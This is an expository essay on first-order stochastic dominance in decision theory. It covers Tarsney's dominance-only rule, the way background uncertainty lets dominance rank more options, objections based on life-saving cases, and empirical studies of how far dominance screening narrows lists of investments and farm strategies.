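# The incompleteness of stochastic dominance and how to choose among undominated options

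## What stochastic dominance ranks and what it leaves unranked

Stochastic dominance compares risky options without relying on anyone's attitude to risk. One option dominates another when it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each payoff level, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Economists, statisticians and philosophers use the idea largely because it needs little information: the possible payoffs, their order from worse to better, and the probability of each. But it leaves many pairs of options unranked, and decision theorists disagree about what a rational agent may do when that happens.

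Stochastic dominance compares *prospects*. An option's prospect is its probability distribution over payoffs, meaning each payoff it might yield and the chance of getting it. A lottery ticket has a prospect, and so does a job offer or a vaccination programme once someone has written out its risks. The payoffs can be dollars, lives saved or anything else that can be ranked from worse to better.

### Two coin tickets

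The philosopher Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives a definition in two parts. Write Pr(O ≥ x) for the probability that option O yields a payoff at least as good as x. Then O stochastically dominates P if and only if

1. Pr(O ≥ x) is at least as high as Pr(P ≥ x) for every payoff x, and
2. Pr(O ≥ x) is strictly higher than Pr(P ≥ x) for at least one x.

This is *first-order* stochastic dominance, called simply "dominance" from here on. There are also higher orders, such as second-order dominance, which ranks more pairs by considering only agents who do not seek risk.

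Tarsney illustrates the definition with two tickets on a fair coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. The Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails and nothing otherwise. Most people would take the Tails ticket, but it does not *statewise* dominate the Heads ticket, because it pays less if the coin lands heads. Statewise dominance is stricter and requires one option to do at least as well as the other in every possible state of the world and better in some state.

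The Tails ticket does dominate stochastically. Both tickets are certain to pay at least 0, and both have a one-half chance of paying at least 1 dollar, but only the Tails ticket can pay at least 2 dollars, also with a one-half chance. Stochastic dominance depends only on how likely each payoff level is, not on which state brings it. An option that dominates statewise therefore also dominates stochastically, but the reverse can fail, as it does with these tickets.

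A graph can show the same comparison. A prospect's *cumulative distribution function*, F(x), gives the probability of a payoff of x or less. It rises from 0 to 1 as x increases, and a lower curve is better because it gives poor payoffs less probability. O dominates P when O's curve is never above P's and is below it somewhere.

### What every increasing utility function agrees on

Expected utility theory gives another way to describe dominance, one that explains why the relation is so hard to reject and so limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents it as the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty. In this theory, each outcome has a number, its utility, and an option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The agent ought to choose an option with the highest expected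 utility.

Utility has to increase with the payoff, but nothing in the theory fixes how fast. An agent who counts the second thousand dollars for much less than the first has a utility function that flattens out, and will turn down gambles that a richer or bolder agent accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the same point about moral value: utility could be any increasing function of total welfare, so expected utility theory alone leaves attitudes to risk open. (Tarsney's examples about saving lives show how far that freedom stretches.)

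Stochastic dominance ranks two prospects exactly when the ranking doesn't depend on which increasing utility function is used. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a paper on statistical tests for dominance, restates the standard result. X dominates Y, meaning that the cumulative curve of X lies nowhere above that of Y, if and only if X has at least as high an expected utility as Y under every increasing utility function for which the expectations exist. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) points out that if X dominates Y and their distributions differ, every agent whose utility strictly increases with the payoff strictly prefers X.

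Building utility out of thresholds shows roughly why this should be true. If the possible payoffs are 0, 50 and 200, and the utility of 0 is zero, an option's expected utility is its chance of yielding at least 50, multiplied by the utility gained in going from 0 to 50, plus its chance of yielding 200, multiplied by the utility gained in going from 50 to 200. These utility gains act as weights, which differ between agents but are always positive. An option that is at least as likely as another to reach each threshold therefore has at least as high an expected utility, whatever the weights.

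### When the curves cross

Stochastic dominance leaves two options unranked when one does better at one threshold and worse at another. For example, it doesn't rank 50 dollars for certain against an even chance of 0 or 200 dollars, because the certain option is more likely to pay at least 50 dollars and the gamble is more likely to pay at least 200.

| Payoff of at least | Chance with the sure 50 | Chance with the gamble |
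|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 1 | 1 |
| 50 dollars | 1 | 1/2 |
| 200 dollars | 0 | 1/2 |

Neither option dominates, because the sure payment is more likely to pay at least 50 dollars and the gamble is more likely to pay at least 200 dollars. On a graph, their cumulative curves cross at 50 dollars. The gamble's curve is higher, and so worse, from 0 up to 50 dollars, and the sure payment's curve is higher from there up to 200 dollars.

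Some increasing utility functions then favour the gamble, and others favour the sure payment. Suppose 0 dollars has a utility of 0 and 200 dollars has a utility of 1. The gamble's expected utility is one half. The sure payment's is the utility of 50 dollars, which could be any number between 0 and 1, so the sure payment is better if that number exceeds one half. If utility is proportional to money, 50 dollars has a utility of 0.25, and the gamble is better. If utility is proportional to the cube root of money, the figure is about 0.63, and the sure payment is better. With the square root it is exactly one half, and the agent is indifferent. Because these increasing utility functions disagree, dominance leaves the two options unranked.

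For this reason dominance is only a *partial* order. It is transitive, so if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C, but it does not rank every pair. As Arnold and colleagues note, two distributions are incomparable whenever their cumulative curves cross. Raising the 200-dollar prize to two million would leave the pattern in the table unchanged, with the sure payment still ahead on the 50-dollar line. Dominance never ranks a sure payment against a gamble if the payment lies strictly between the gamble's worst and best payoffs.

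Unlike stochastic dominance, a rule that compares means ranks every pair of options with finite means, including this one, where the gamble's mean is 100 dollars against 50. A dominant option always has a mean at least as high as that of the option it dominates (where the means exist), but a higher mean is not enough for dominance. Arnold and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Brockett and Kahane that no finite number of inequalities between moments (the mean and its higher-power relatives, from which one computes variance and skewness) implies dominance.

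### Forbidding dominated options, and forbidding nothing else

Choosing among prospects requires a rule as well as an order. There are two candidate rules, and one has much more support than the other.

The modest rule is that it is irrational to choose an option when another available option stochastically dominates it. Tarsney regards this requirement as "almost entirely uncontroversial", and supports it with an argument that the coin tickets illustrate. If the Tails ticket paid its 2 dollars on heads instead, its prospect would be the same, since heads and tails are equally likely, but it would now statewise dominate the Heads ticket, beating it on heads and tying with it on tails. So anyone who accepts that statewise dominated options are irrational, and that only the prospect matters to whether an option is permissible, must also reject stochastically dominated options. The argument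 depends mostly on the premise that only the prospect matters. Tarsney defends it by arguing that if somebody really does care about winning on heads rather than tails, the value of the payoffs should already reflect that.

There is also an informal argument for the requirement not to choose dominated options. For any outcome a dominated option might produce, the dominating option is at least as likely to produce one at least as good, so it is hard to see what reason could remain for choosing the dominated option. The main rivals to expected utility theory also accept the requirement, including theories that let agents give extra weight to an option's worst outcomes. Even in the study of how people actually choose, a later version of prospect theory replaced the original largely because the original allowed violations of dominance.

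Under the bolder *dominance-only rule*, an option is permissible if and only if no other available option stochastically dominates it. Tarsney calls this the Stochastic Dominance Theory of Rational Choice and defends it, but admits that it is "radically revisionary". The only earlier advocate Tarsney knows of is the economist Charles Manski, who in 2011 wavered between this rule and an even more permissive one that also allows stochastically dominated options, as long as no other option dominates them statewise.

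For a single pair of options, the dominance-only rule is no more permissive than the axioms of expected utility theory. Tarsney observes that, given only a fixed ordering of payoffs, someone can prefer O to P without violating those axioms if and only if P does not dominate O. The rule is more permissive across several choices. Suppose an agent prefers a sure 50 dollars to an even chance of 200. Now halve both chances of winning, so that the agent chooses between a one-half chance of 50 dollars and a one-quarter chance of 200. An expected utility maximiser must again prefer the 50-dollar option, because halving the probabilities halves both expected utilities. Under the dominance-only rule, the agent may switch to the 200-dollar option, because neither option dominates the other in either choice and the rule places no constraint between the two choices. Much of the dispute is over whether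 a theory of rationality should allow such switches.

### Completeness, indifference and gaps

The dominance-only rule leaves the agent free to choose any undominated option. What preferences the agent has between options that dominance does not rank is a separate question.

Preferences are *complete* if, of any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) point out that both classic axiom systems behind expected utility theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern's and Savage's, assume completeness. An agent is *indifferent* between two prospects when each is at least as preferred as the other, and has a *preferential gap* when neither is. A gap can remain after one prospect is slightly improved, which is the usual reason for distinguishing gaps from indifference.

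Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet. Law pays better, poetry would be more fulfilling, and the person has no precise rate at which to trade pay against fulfilment. So there may be a preferential gap between the two careers, meaning that the person prefers neither and an extra dollar of salary on either side need not change that.

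An agent may still rank two options that dominance leaves unranked. For example, one who maximises expected money prefers the gamble to the sure 50. That agent's ranking is a *completion* of the dominance order, which means it keeps every ranking that dominance gives and also ranks the remaining pairs. Another agent might have only the preferences that dominance requires, and would then leave unranked every pair whose curves cross. The dominance-only rule permits both agents to take either option in such a pair.

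Gaps also create one of the few cases in which philosophers dispute the requirement to reject dominated options. Suppose an agent has a gap between outcomes A and B, and slightly improving either one, to A+ or B+, does not close it. One gamble gives A on heads and B on tails. Another gives B+ on heads and A+ on tails. The second dominates because it offers improved versions of the same outcomes with the same probabilities. But however the coin lands, the agent will not prefer what the second gamble delivers to what the first would have delivered, because there is a gap between B+ and A and between A+ and B. Some philosophers conclude that it is permissible not to prefer the second gamble.

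Francis and Gustafsson side with dominance. In the career version, where the improvement is one extra dollar of salary, the two gambles are equal on fulfilment and the improved gamble is better overall on pay, so neither of the two things the person cares about counts against it. That seems a strong reply when two such considerations produce the gap. But it doesn't settle how to state dominance for every kind of value. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, argues that the usual formulation is wrong where values are incommensurable or infinite, even if the idea behind it is sound. None of this affects payoffs in dollars, since any two amounts are comparable.

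### Background uncertainty

The comparisons so far treat each option in isolation, but people rarely face one risk at a time. Tarsney's example is a young investor who is choosing a fund and cares only about total wealth at retirement. That total is the fund's yield plus the value of everything else the investor will own. Uncertainty about everything else is *background uncertainty*, and it does not depend on which fund the investor chooses or how that fund performs. Adding it to both options can make one dominate the other when neither did before. Pomatto and colleagues proved that whenever one gamble has a higher mean than another, some independent background risk makes the first dominate once the agent adds that risk to both. Dominance that already held survives the addition. Roughly, a wide background smooths the two cumulative curves until only the difference in means shows. The background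 must have thick tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls away slowly. Tarsney finds that tails that shrink exponentially or more slowly are enough if the distribution is also wide. The required width can be modest. If the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides, the even chance of 200 dollars dominates the sure 50 once the standard deviation passes about 116 dollars. A purely normal background has tails that are too thin, so it leaves these two options unranked however wide it is. For a bet that wins 12 dollars or loses 10 at even odds, Pomatto and colleagues construct a background that is 99 per cent normal, with a standard deviation of 3,525 dollars, under which taking the bet dominates declining it. Options whose advantage rests on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff need far more background uncertainty than in these examples.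 Tarsney counts that in favour of the dominance-only rule, since it leaves people free to decline such long shots.

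## Saving ten lives or a thousand: choices that dominance does not settle

Without background uncertainty, the dominance-only rule permits choices that almost nobody would defend. Tarsney gives two examples, both set in an emergency where many people are in danger, only the number of survivors matters, and every life counts equally.

In the first case, one option has a 0.51 chance of saving ten people and the other has a 0.5 chance of saving a thousand. An option that fails saves nobody. The first option is more likely to save at least ten people (0.51 against 0.5), and the second is more likely to save at least a thousand (0.5 against 0). Neither dominates, so the rule permits an agent to try for the ten, although that saves 5.1 people on average instead of 500. The only advantage of trying for the ten is that it is one percentage point more likely to save anyone. If both chances were 0.5,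 trying for the thousand would dominate.

In the second example, one option saves 1,000 people for certain, and the other has a 0.01 chance of saving 1,001 and otherwise saves nobody. The certain option is far more likely to save at least 1,000 (1 against 0.01), but only the gamble can save 1,001, so neither option dominates the other. The rule therefore permits an agent to give up saving 1,000 people for certain in exchange for a small chance of saving one more. Tarsney raises this case against expected utility theory, but the definition of dominance gives the same result.

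Tarsney agrees that a complete theory of choice should recommend trying to save the thousand in the first example, but defends the rule on the grounds that real agents nearly always have background uncertainty.

### Methuselah's Choice and Methuselah's Box

It may seem odd that uncertainty about distant things an agent's choice doesn't affect could change what the agent ought to do. Tarsney tries to make this intuitive by imagining Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, whose life so far has been neither good nor bad. Methuselah makes a single choice, between 100 years of happy life for certain and a gamble with a 0.1 chance of 1,500 happy years and a 0.9 chance of none.

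The gamble has the higher mean, 150 years against 100. But the sure option is more likely to give at least 100 years, and only the gamble can give 1,500, so neither dominates. Tarsney finds both choices permissible. This verdict is much easier to accept than the ones about saving lives. The usual argument for going by averages is that doing so works out better over many gambles, but Methuselah knows he won't face many.

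Now suppose that after Methuselah chooses, a box draws a number from a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000. The distribution is bell-shaped with very thick tails, and half of its probability lies between -10,000 and 10,000. Methuselah receives that many extra years, happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative. Happy and unhappy years cancel, so a prize of 1,500 and a draw of -2,000 leave him with 500 unhappy years.

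With the box, the gamble is ahead at every level:

| Total happy years, at least | Chance with the sure 100 | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| -10,000 | 75.16% | 75.22% |
| 0 | 50.32% | 50.47% |
| 100 | 50.00% | 50.16% |
| 1,500 | 45.57% | 45.73% |
| 10,000 | 25.16% | 25.26% |

This is because, for any target total, the sure 100 years turn a miss into a success when the box leaves Methuselah short by at most 100 years. The gamble does so when the box leaves him short by at most 1,500 years and the gamble, which has a 0.1 probability of paying off, does pay off. So the gamble gives the better chance of reaching the target if the box is more than ten times as likely to leave him short by at most 1,500 years as by at most 100.

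If the curve were flat, the wider band would contain 15 times as much. The curve's height changes by a factor of at most about 1.16 over 1,500 years, so the wider band always contains at least 13 times as much, and the gamble therefore dominates.

Tarsney proves a general version of this, which compares two sums. The first is the amount by which one option's chance of reaching each payoff level exceeds the other's, added up over the levels where that option is ahead. For Methuselah's gamble, this is 0.1 over the 1,400 years between 100 and 1,500, or 140. The second is the amount by which its chance falls short, added up over the levels where it is behind. This is 0.9 over the first 100 years, or 90. The option dominates if the ratio of the first sum to the second, here about 1.56, exceeds the largest factor by which the background's height changes across the range of payoffs, here about 1.16.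 Stretching a thick-tailed background brings that factor closer to 1, so a wide enough one lets the option with the higher mean dominate.

The box also changes the reasons Methuselah could give. The sure option used to guarantee at least 100 happy years, but with the box it no longer guarantees any, and whatever total Methuselah hopes for, the gamble offers a better chance of it. Tarsney then replaces Methuselah with Alice, a utilitarian who is just as uncertain about the total welfare of the universe. It makes no difference to a utilitarian whose welfare is at stake, so if Methuselah ought to gamble, Alice ought to as well.

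The Cauchy box comes from the 2019 version of Tarsney's paper. The 2020 version uses a Laplace distribution with the same scale, and the gamble still dominates, as it would with any Laplace scale above about 1,580 years. Unlike a Laplace distribution, a Cauchy distribution has no mean, so with the original box neither of Methuselah's options has an expected number of years, but dominance still ranks them. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that if the value of humanity's future has a distribution like the Cauchy, theories that go by expected value alone cannot rank any real option above any other.

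The same calculation shows that very little background uncertainty is needed to rule out the life-saving choices that seem to count most against stochastic dominance. With a Laplace background, trying to save the thousand dominates trying to save the ten once the background's standard deviation exceeds about 3.6 lives. Saving 1,000 for certain dominates a 0.01 chance of saving 1,001 once the standard deviation exceeds about a third of a life.

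### A small chance of saving two thousand

Dominance can leave a long shot with a large prize optional even when it has the higher expected value. Tarsney compares doing nothing with a gamble that has a 0.5 chance of causing one death, a probability p of saving 2,000 lives, and otherwise no effect. The gamble is better in expectation when p is above 0.00025. Tarsney models background uncertainty with a Laplace distribution that has 95 per cent of its probability within 500 lives of zero. The gamble then dominates doing nothing only if p is above about 0.0030, twelve times the first threshold. Between the two thresholds, the agent may decline the gamble, even though near the upper one it would save a net average of about 5.5 lives.

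When the prize is only two lives, the thresholds almost coincide, at 0.25 and about 0.2523.

The difference comes from the lower tail of the background. The possible death can push the outcome below a given very bad total only if the background is less than one life above that total, while the possible prize can lift the outcome to that total only if the background is below it. In the lower tail of this distribution, the background is about 0.6 per cent as likely to be in the first range as in the second. The death has a probability of one half, so p must be at least half of 0.6 per cent to compensate. A larger prize hardly helps, because 2,000 lives are already enough to make up the shortfall in nearly every case where the background is below the total. With a prize of two million lives, the gamble would be better in expectation at any p above 0.00000025, but it would still need a p of about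 0.003 to dominate.

This gives the rule an answer to the case the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls Pascal's Mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return with an enormous reward. If you doubt it, the stranger promises more, until the expected value of handing over the wallet exceeds the value of keeping it. An agent who maximises expected value can refuse only if the promise becomes less credible at least as fast as the reward grows. Under the dominance-only rule, an agent can refuse if the probability of getting the reward is below a threshold that does not fall as the reward grows.

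The threshold depends on the width of the background. For the 2,000-life prize, a Laplace background ten times as wide would lower it from 0.0030 to about 0.0004. Tarsney thinks that people who care about the total value of the universe should be far more uncertain than that, with at least a billion lives' worth of value between the quartiles of their distribution. If they must choose between saving ten lives for certain and a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number, the long shot could become compulsory at a probability of roughly one in a hundred million. Tarsney accepts this, because the argument against dominated options is much stronger than intuitions about long shots. So the rule lets agents refuse some long shots, but perhaps fewer than its appeal suggests.

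Both thresholds are the same in the 2019 and 2020 versions. Tarsney's curriculum vitae (2025) does not list *Exceeding Expectations* among the published articles, but it lists *Expected Value, to a Point* as forthcoming in *Noûs*. Judging by its subtitle, *Moral Decision-Making under Background Uncertainty*, the forthcoming paper is probably the successor to *Exceeding Expectations*.

### Does expected utility theory do better?

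Expected utility theory is no stricter than the dominance-only rule about a single pair of options, so it permits both choices. An agent may try to save the ten if the other 990 lives add less than 2 per cent to the utility of the first ten, and may gamble on saving 1,001 if the last life adds more than 99 times the utility of the first thousand together. These utility functions are bizarre, but they are increasing, and a single function could have both features.

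Across several choices the theory is stricter. Anyone who prefers a 0.51 chance of saving ten to a 0.5 chance of saving a thousand must also prefer saving ten for certain to a 0.98 chance of saving a thousand. So the comparison with expected utility theory is a good defence of the rule for a single choice, and a weaker one for a pattern of choices. (It is not obvious that applying a bizarre utility function consistently is much of an improvement.)

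Background uncertainty doesn't help decide between the two theories either, because once trying for the thousand dominates, all expected utility maximisers must choose it too. Tarsney offers this to them as a "friendly" addition to their theory. It isn't a reason to drop their other axioms. For that, Tarsney points to the weaker assumptions that dominance needs and to cases where expectations are infinite or undefined.

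A stricter theory would make utility proportional to the number of lives saved, which rules out both bad choices. But it also requires an agent to prefer a one in 10^30 chance of creating 10^52 future lives to any certain rescue of fewer than 10^22 people. Tarsney and many others think that declining such a long shot is at least permissible, so the looseness of the dominance-only rule looks like an advantage here.

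But declining long shots requires only the freedom to be cautious. Gambling on saving 1,001 people, when the certain option saves almost as many, requires the freedom to be reckless. Wanting to permit caution is no reason to permit that recklessness, or to let a one-point difference in probability outweigh 990 lives. Almost stochastic dominance, which allows small enough violations of dominance, could forbid both choices.

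### Leaving it to ethics

Some decision theorists would say that rationality only requires coherence, and that ethics should decide how much risk to take with people's lives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, what an agent morally ought to do under uncertainty differs from what it would be rational to do given the agent's moral commitments. Tarsney replies that some discipline has to condemn the bad choices, whether that is decision theory or ethics.

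Some ethical principles could do this, such as the *ex ante* Pareto principle, which favours an option if it is better for each person, taking the uncertainty into account. Suppose that a thousand people are in danger and the smaller rescue would save ten of them, chosen at random. Each person has a 0.0051 chance of being saved by the smaller rescue and a 0.5 chance of being saved by the larger one, so the principle requires the larger rescue. It also requires saving 1,000 of 1,001 people for certain, provided that the person left out is chosen at random.

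If everyone knows in advance who the ten are, the principle no longer settles the choice, because those ten have a slightly better chance with the smaller rescue. The principle can also favour long shots. A one-in-a-hundred-million chance of saving a billion people gives each of them ten times the chance of survival that they would have if one of them, chosen at random, were certain to be saved. Tarsney notes that the best-known theorem built on such principles, by the economist John Harsanyi, again requires accepting extreme long shots.

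In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao gives a different argument for the moral principle of always choosing the option with the highest expected moral value. Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to follow this principle when they think about the larger series to which a decision belongs. The argument seems persuasive for rescues that resemble many others, but it is much weaker for Methuselah, who makes only one choice, or for a chance of one in 10^30, which no realistic series of decisions could average out.

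An ethical principle can rule out the worst examples, but then the dominance-only rule no longer fully determines what an agent may do. That would be a small concession for someone who wanted only a theory of rationality. Tarsney wants the rule to explain more, including why people should ordinarily save the larger expected number.

### Sempere's objection

Sempere, in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it "absurd" to hold that one decision is rationally better than another only when it dominates. Sempere takes this to mean that a decision's choiceworthiness is undefined whenever dominance fails to rank it. Tarsney's view is slightly different, since it assigns choiceworthiness to payoffs and implies only that either option is permissible. But the objection still applies, because anyone who thinks it plainly better to try to save the thousand will find it nearly as hard to accept that trying to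 save the ten is permissible.

Sempere would keep expected value as the main theory and use dominance as a backup where expected values are uninformative. Suppose one game pays 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8 and so on, and another pays exactly twice as much at each step. Both have infinite expected value, but the second dominates. But if the first game's lowest prize rises from 1 to 100, the first game becomes more likely than the second to pay at least 100, so neither dominates. Sempere would still choose the second and suggests that further principles could justify this.

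This arrangement (the reverse of using expected value as a tie-break among undominated options) gives the answers most people would want in the life-saving examples. But it still requires choosing an extreme long shot whenever the long shot's expected value is finite and higher than the alternative's.

### Agents without the right background

How strongly the examples count against the rule depends on who has enough background uncertainty of the right kind. Tarsney argues that anyone who gives weight to the total value of the universe has it. There is no known upper limit on the size of the universe, and a standard way of assigning probabilities to its possible sizes gives a distribution with very thick tails. Someone unsure which distribution is correct needs only a small credence in a thick-tailed one, because a mixture of distributions inherits the thickest tails among them.

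The argument is weaker for people with narrower concerns. Someone who cares only about one village may be certain that its total welfare cannot fall below some floor. Trying to save the thousand then never dominates trying to save the ten, however uncertain this person is about everything above the floor. Saving either group is enough to reach any total within ten lives of the floor, and trying to save the ten is more likely to reach those totals because its chance of success is one percentage point higher. Tarsney is inclined to think that nobody should be certain of such a floor, but acknowledges that this is controversial and does not defend it.

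Background uncertainty may also be too narrow for dominance to settle a choice. If Methuselah's numbers are divided by 100, the choice is between one extra year of life for certain and a 0.1 chance of 15 extra years. To dominate, the gamble needs a Laplace background with a standard deviation of about 22 years. That is a lot of uncertainty about one person's remaining lifespan, which cannot fall below zero. An egoist who cares only about length of life may therefore take the sure year. Tarsney replies that uncertainty about one's own lifetime welfare is large compared with the stakes of most ordinary choices, which is plausible for small decisions but less so for large ones.

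The background must also be independent of what the options yield. If a donor doesn't know whether insects are conscious, that uncertainty affects both the value already in the world and the value of a project to help insects, so the donor cannot treat all of it as background. Tarsney's theorems do not cover the uncertainty that the two values share. Tarsney also says little about an infinite universe, where it is unclear how to compare total value.

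Finally, a rescuer might care only about how many people this rescue saves, not about the total number of people who are alive and well. Uncertainty about distant galaxies then doesn't make the rescuer's payoffs any more uncertain, so the dominance-only rule still permits the rescuer to pass up saving 1,000 people for a 0.01 chance of saving 1,001.

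## Screening real investments and policies: how many options dominance eliminates

Philosophers invented the rescues and Methuselah's gamble to test the dominance-only rule, so these cases are poor evidence of how often dominance fails to rank ordinary options. Investors and farmers often have long lists of options and some record of each one's past returns. Since around 1970 economists have used dominance to shorten such lists, and they call the undominated options that remain the *efficient set*.

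In *The Empirical Studies*, a chapter of a 1998 book on dominance, Levy judges a decision rule by how little it assumes and how small an efficient set it leaves. First-order dominance assumes the least, only that people prefer more to less, but Levy warns that its efficient set may be hardly smaller than the original list of options.

### A benchmark from the ballot problem

Suppose options A and B each have n equally likely payoffs, with all 2n drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Then the options differ only by luck, and the chance that one dominates the other is 2/(n + 1).

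When A and B each have n equally likely payoffs, A dominates B if A's best payoff beats B's best, A's second-best beats B's second-best, and so on down to the worst. We can also check this by listing all 2n payoffs from highest to lowest and labeling each one A or B. A dominates B if, at every point down the list, at least as many As as Bs have appeared.

This is a version of the nineteenth-century ballot problem. Candidates A and B each receive n votes, a clerk counts the ballots in random order, and the problem is to find the chance that A never trails.

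There are C(2n, n) possible orders, the number of ways to choose n of the 2n places for A, and all are equally likely. To count the orders in which A trails at some point, we find the first point where B is one ahead and change every later A to B and every later B to A. The later letters originally include one more A than B, so they now include one more B than A, and the new list has n + 1 Bs and n − 1 As. Every list with those totals comes from exactly one original, because B must take the lead somewhere in it, and swapping the letters after the first such point restores the original. A therefore trails at some point in C(2n, n + 1) of the orders, which is a fraction n/(n + 1), so the chance that A never trails is 1/(n + 1). B has the same chance, and the two cannot happen together, so the chance that either A or B never trails is 2/(n + 1).

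If options A and B have two payoffs each, the four payoffs can be ordered from best to worst in six ways. A dominates in AABB and ABAB, and B dominates in BBAA and BABA. Neither dominates in ABBA or BAAB, because one option has both the best and the worst payoff. If all orders are equally likely, dominance ranks two thirds of pairs when each option has two payoffs, 18 per cent when each has 10, and 2 per cent when each has 100.

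Fried (2019), in *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable*, reached the same formula by fixing n + 1 payoff levels and drawing each option's probabilities uniformly at random, instead of fixing the probabilities and drawing the payoffs. Dominance ranks every pair of options when there are two payoff levels, two thirds of pairs when there are three, and a fifth when there are ten. With three levels, for example, it cannot rank an equal chance of each payoff against an even chance of the best and the worst.

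Screening a long list can eliminate many options even when dominance is rare between pairs, because one dominating option is enough to rule out another. Among 1,000 options like those in the benchmark, an option has on average 999/(n + 1) others that dominate it.

| Payoffs per option | Chance that one of a pair dominates | Average number of the other 999 options that dominate a given option |
|---|---|---|
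| 2 | 67% | 333 |
| 10 | 18% | 91 |
| 100 | 2% | 10 |

With two payoffs each, only about four of the thousand options would survive on average. With 100 payoffs each, the number of survivors is harder to work out. An option is dominated by ten others on average, but this number varies widely. A great many options may dominate a poor one, while none dominates the option with the highest worst payoff, however bad its other payoffs are.

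Options in practice usually differ by more than chance, so dominance ranks more pairs than in the benchmark. For example, suppose one option has two payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 dollars, and another has two drawn uniformly between 50 and 150 dollars. One of them dominates the other about 90 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent in the benchmark. If the second range were entirely above the first, the second option would always dominate. But dominance never ranks two different prospects with the same finite mean, because a dominating prospect must have a higher mean.

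### Stocks and mutual funds

Porter and Gaumnitz (1972), in *Stochastic Dominance vs. Mean-Variance Portfolio Analysis*, compared dominance with the *mean-variance* rule, which uses only the mean and variance (spread) of returns. The rule drops an investment if another has at least as high a mean and no more variance, and does better on at least one of the two.

Cochran reports in *Stochastic Dominance*, a survey for agricultural economists, that 40 of 893 stocks survived second-order dominance, which considers only investors who do not seek risk. Third-order dominance, which also assumes, roughly, that investors mind a given risk less as they get richer, left 31. The mean-variance rule left 39, and 24 of these also survived the second-order test.

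So the second-order test eliminated more than 95 per cent of the stocks. Cochran's summary of the study doesn't include a first-order count, but at least 40 stocks must have survived the first-order test, because any stock dominated at first order is also dominated at second order. The small efficient sets therefore show how many options screening can eliminate when investors are assumed to dislike risk, but give only a lower limit on how many remain without that assumption.

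The mean-variance rule and second-order dominance differed most on investments with low means and low variances, which the mean-variance rule tends to keep. For example, a fund that always returns 1 per cent has no variance, so the mean-variance rule keeps it even if another fund returns either 2 or 5 per cent. The second fund dominates the first at first order, since even its worst return is higher than 1 per cent.

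How the researcher prepares the data also affects which investments survive. In 1973 Porter estimated the same returns monthly and quarterly. Depending on the estimate, between 28 and 83 per cent of the investments that survived the second- or third-order test also survived the mean-variance rule.

A small efficient set is of little use to an investor if the options in it do no better afterwards. *Testing the predictive power of expost efficient portfolios* examined 100 mutual funds that operated continuously from 1959 to 1980. It applied nine decision rules to past returns to select funds, then measured their later performance by final wealth and expected utility. Investors could have done significantly better by selecting funds with second-order dominance, third-order dominance or mean-variance rules, in versions that let the investor also hold a riskless asset. This is encouraging for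 screening in general, but it is not evidence for first-order dominance on its own. The sample also excluded every fund that closed before 1980, and those funds had probably performed worse.

### Farm decisions

Agricultural economists have used dominance to compare ways of storing grain, selling crops and insuring against bad harvests. Cochran reports that King and Robison compared several screening rules in 1984 and found first-order dominance ineffective for distinguishing between strategies.

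In 1981 the same two researchers had estimated how often such rules go wrong. Second-order dominance ranked a pair of strategies incorrectly 2 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent of the time it failed to rank a pair when the decision makers in question did prefer one of them. First-order dominance ranks only pairs that second-order dominance also ranks, so it must have missed at least as many preferences.

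King and Robison also tested a more flexible rule, in which the researcher chooses the range of risk attitudes that the ranking must respect. Narrowing the range cut missed preferences from 91 to 9 per cent but raised incorrect rankings from 2 to 28 per cent. That increase is a serious drawback when advising a particular farmer whose attitude to risk may lie outside the range.

Borrowing can shrink the efficient set without any assumption about attitudes to risk. Suppose that a 100-dollar stake in option A gains 1 or 9 dollars with equal chances, and the same stake in option B loses 1 dollar or gains 12. Neither option dominates the other. But a farmer who can borrow another 100 dollars at 2 per cent interest can put 200 dollars into A. This stake gains 2 or 18 dollars before interest and 0 or 16 dollars after it, so it dominates B. For any stake in B, twice that stake in A, with half of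 it borrowed, is likewise dominant.

Gloy, in *Essays on agricultural risk management and agribusiness marketing*, simulated the gross returns of several strategies for managing farm risk and applied first-order dominance with and without allowing farmers to borrow and lend. Allowing it cut the first-order efficient set by 87 per cent in one case and 69 per cent in another, nearly as much as assuming that farmers are averse to risk. However, the method assumes that farmers can borrow at a riskless rate, which may be too optimistic for a farmer who is already in debt.

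### Crossings in the tails

Levy and Hanoch (1970), in *Relative Effectiveness of Efficiency Criteria for Portfolio Selection*, assume that investors know the distributions of returns completely. In practice, researchers have only samples, such as ten years of harvests or a hundred months of share prices, and compare their cumulative curves. The sample curves can cross when the true ones don't, and one can lie entirely below the other when neither option is actually better.

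Stein, Pfaffenberger and Kumar (1983) study the second error in *On the Estimation Risk in First-Order Stochastic Dominance*. They give results for the probability of finding dominance when both samples come from the same distribution, so that any dominance found is false. For independent samples of equal size, this probability follows from the ballot argument. A researcher would find false dominance in a third of pairs with five observations per sample, and in 2 per cent of pairs with 100.

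Larger samples reduce that error, but they do much less to prevent chance crossings from hiding real dominance. The better option has to win at every rank, so a single terrible month can block it. Suppose that both options' returns follow Laplace distributions of the same width, and one has a mean a full standard deviation higher. The true curves never cross, but in large independent samples the better option's worst observation is still lower than the other's about 20 per cent of the time. Adding more data doesn't reduce this rate, because both samples reach further into the tail as they grow. The better option's best observation is also lower than the other's about as often. Together the two extremes block dominance in about 35 per cent of such comparisons, before counting any crossings in between.

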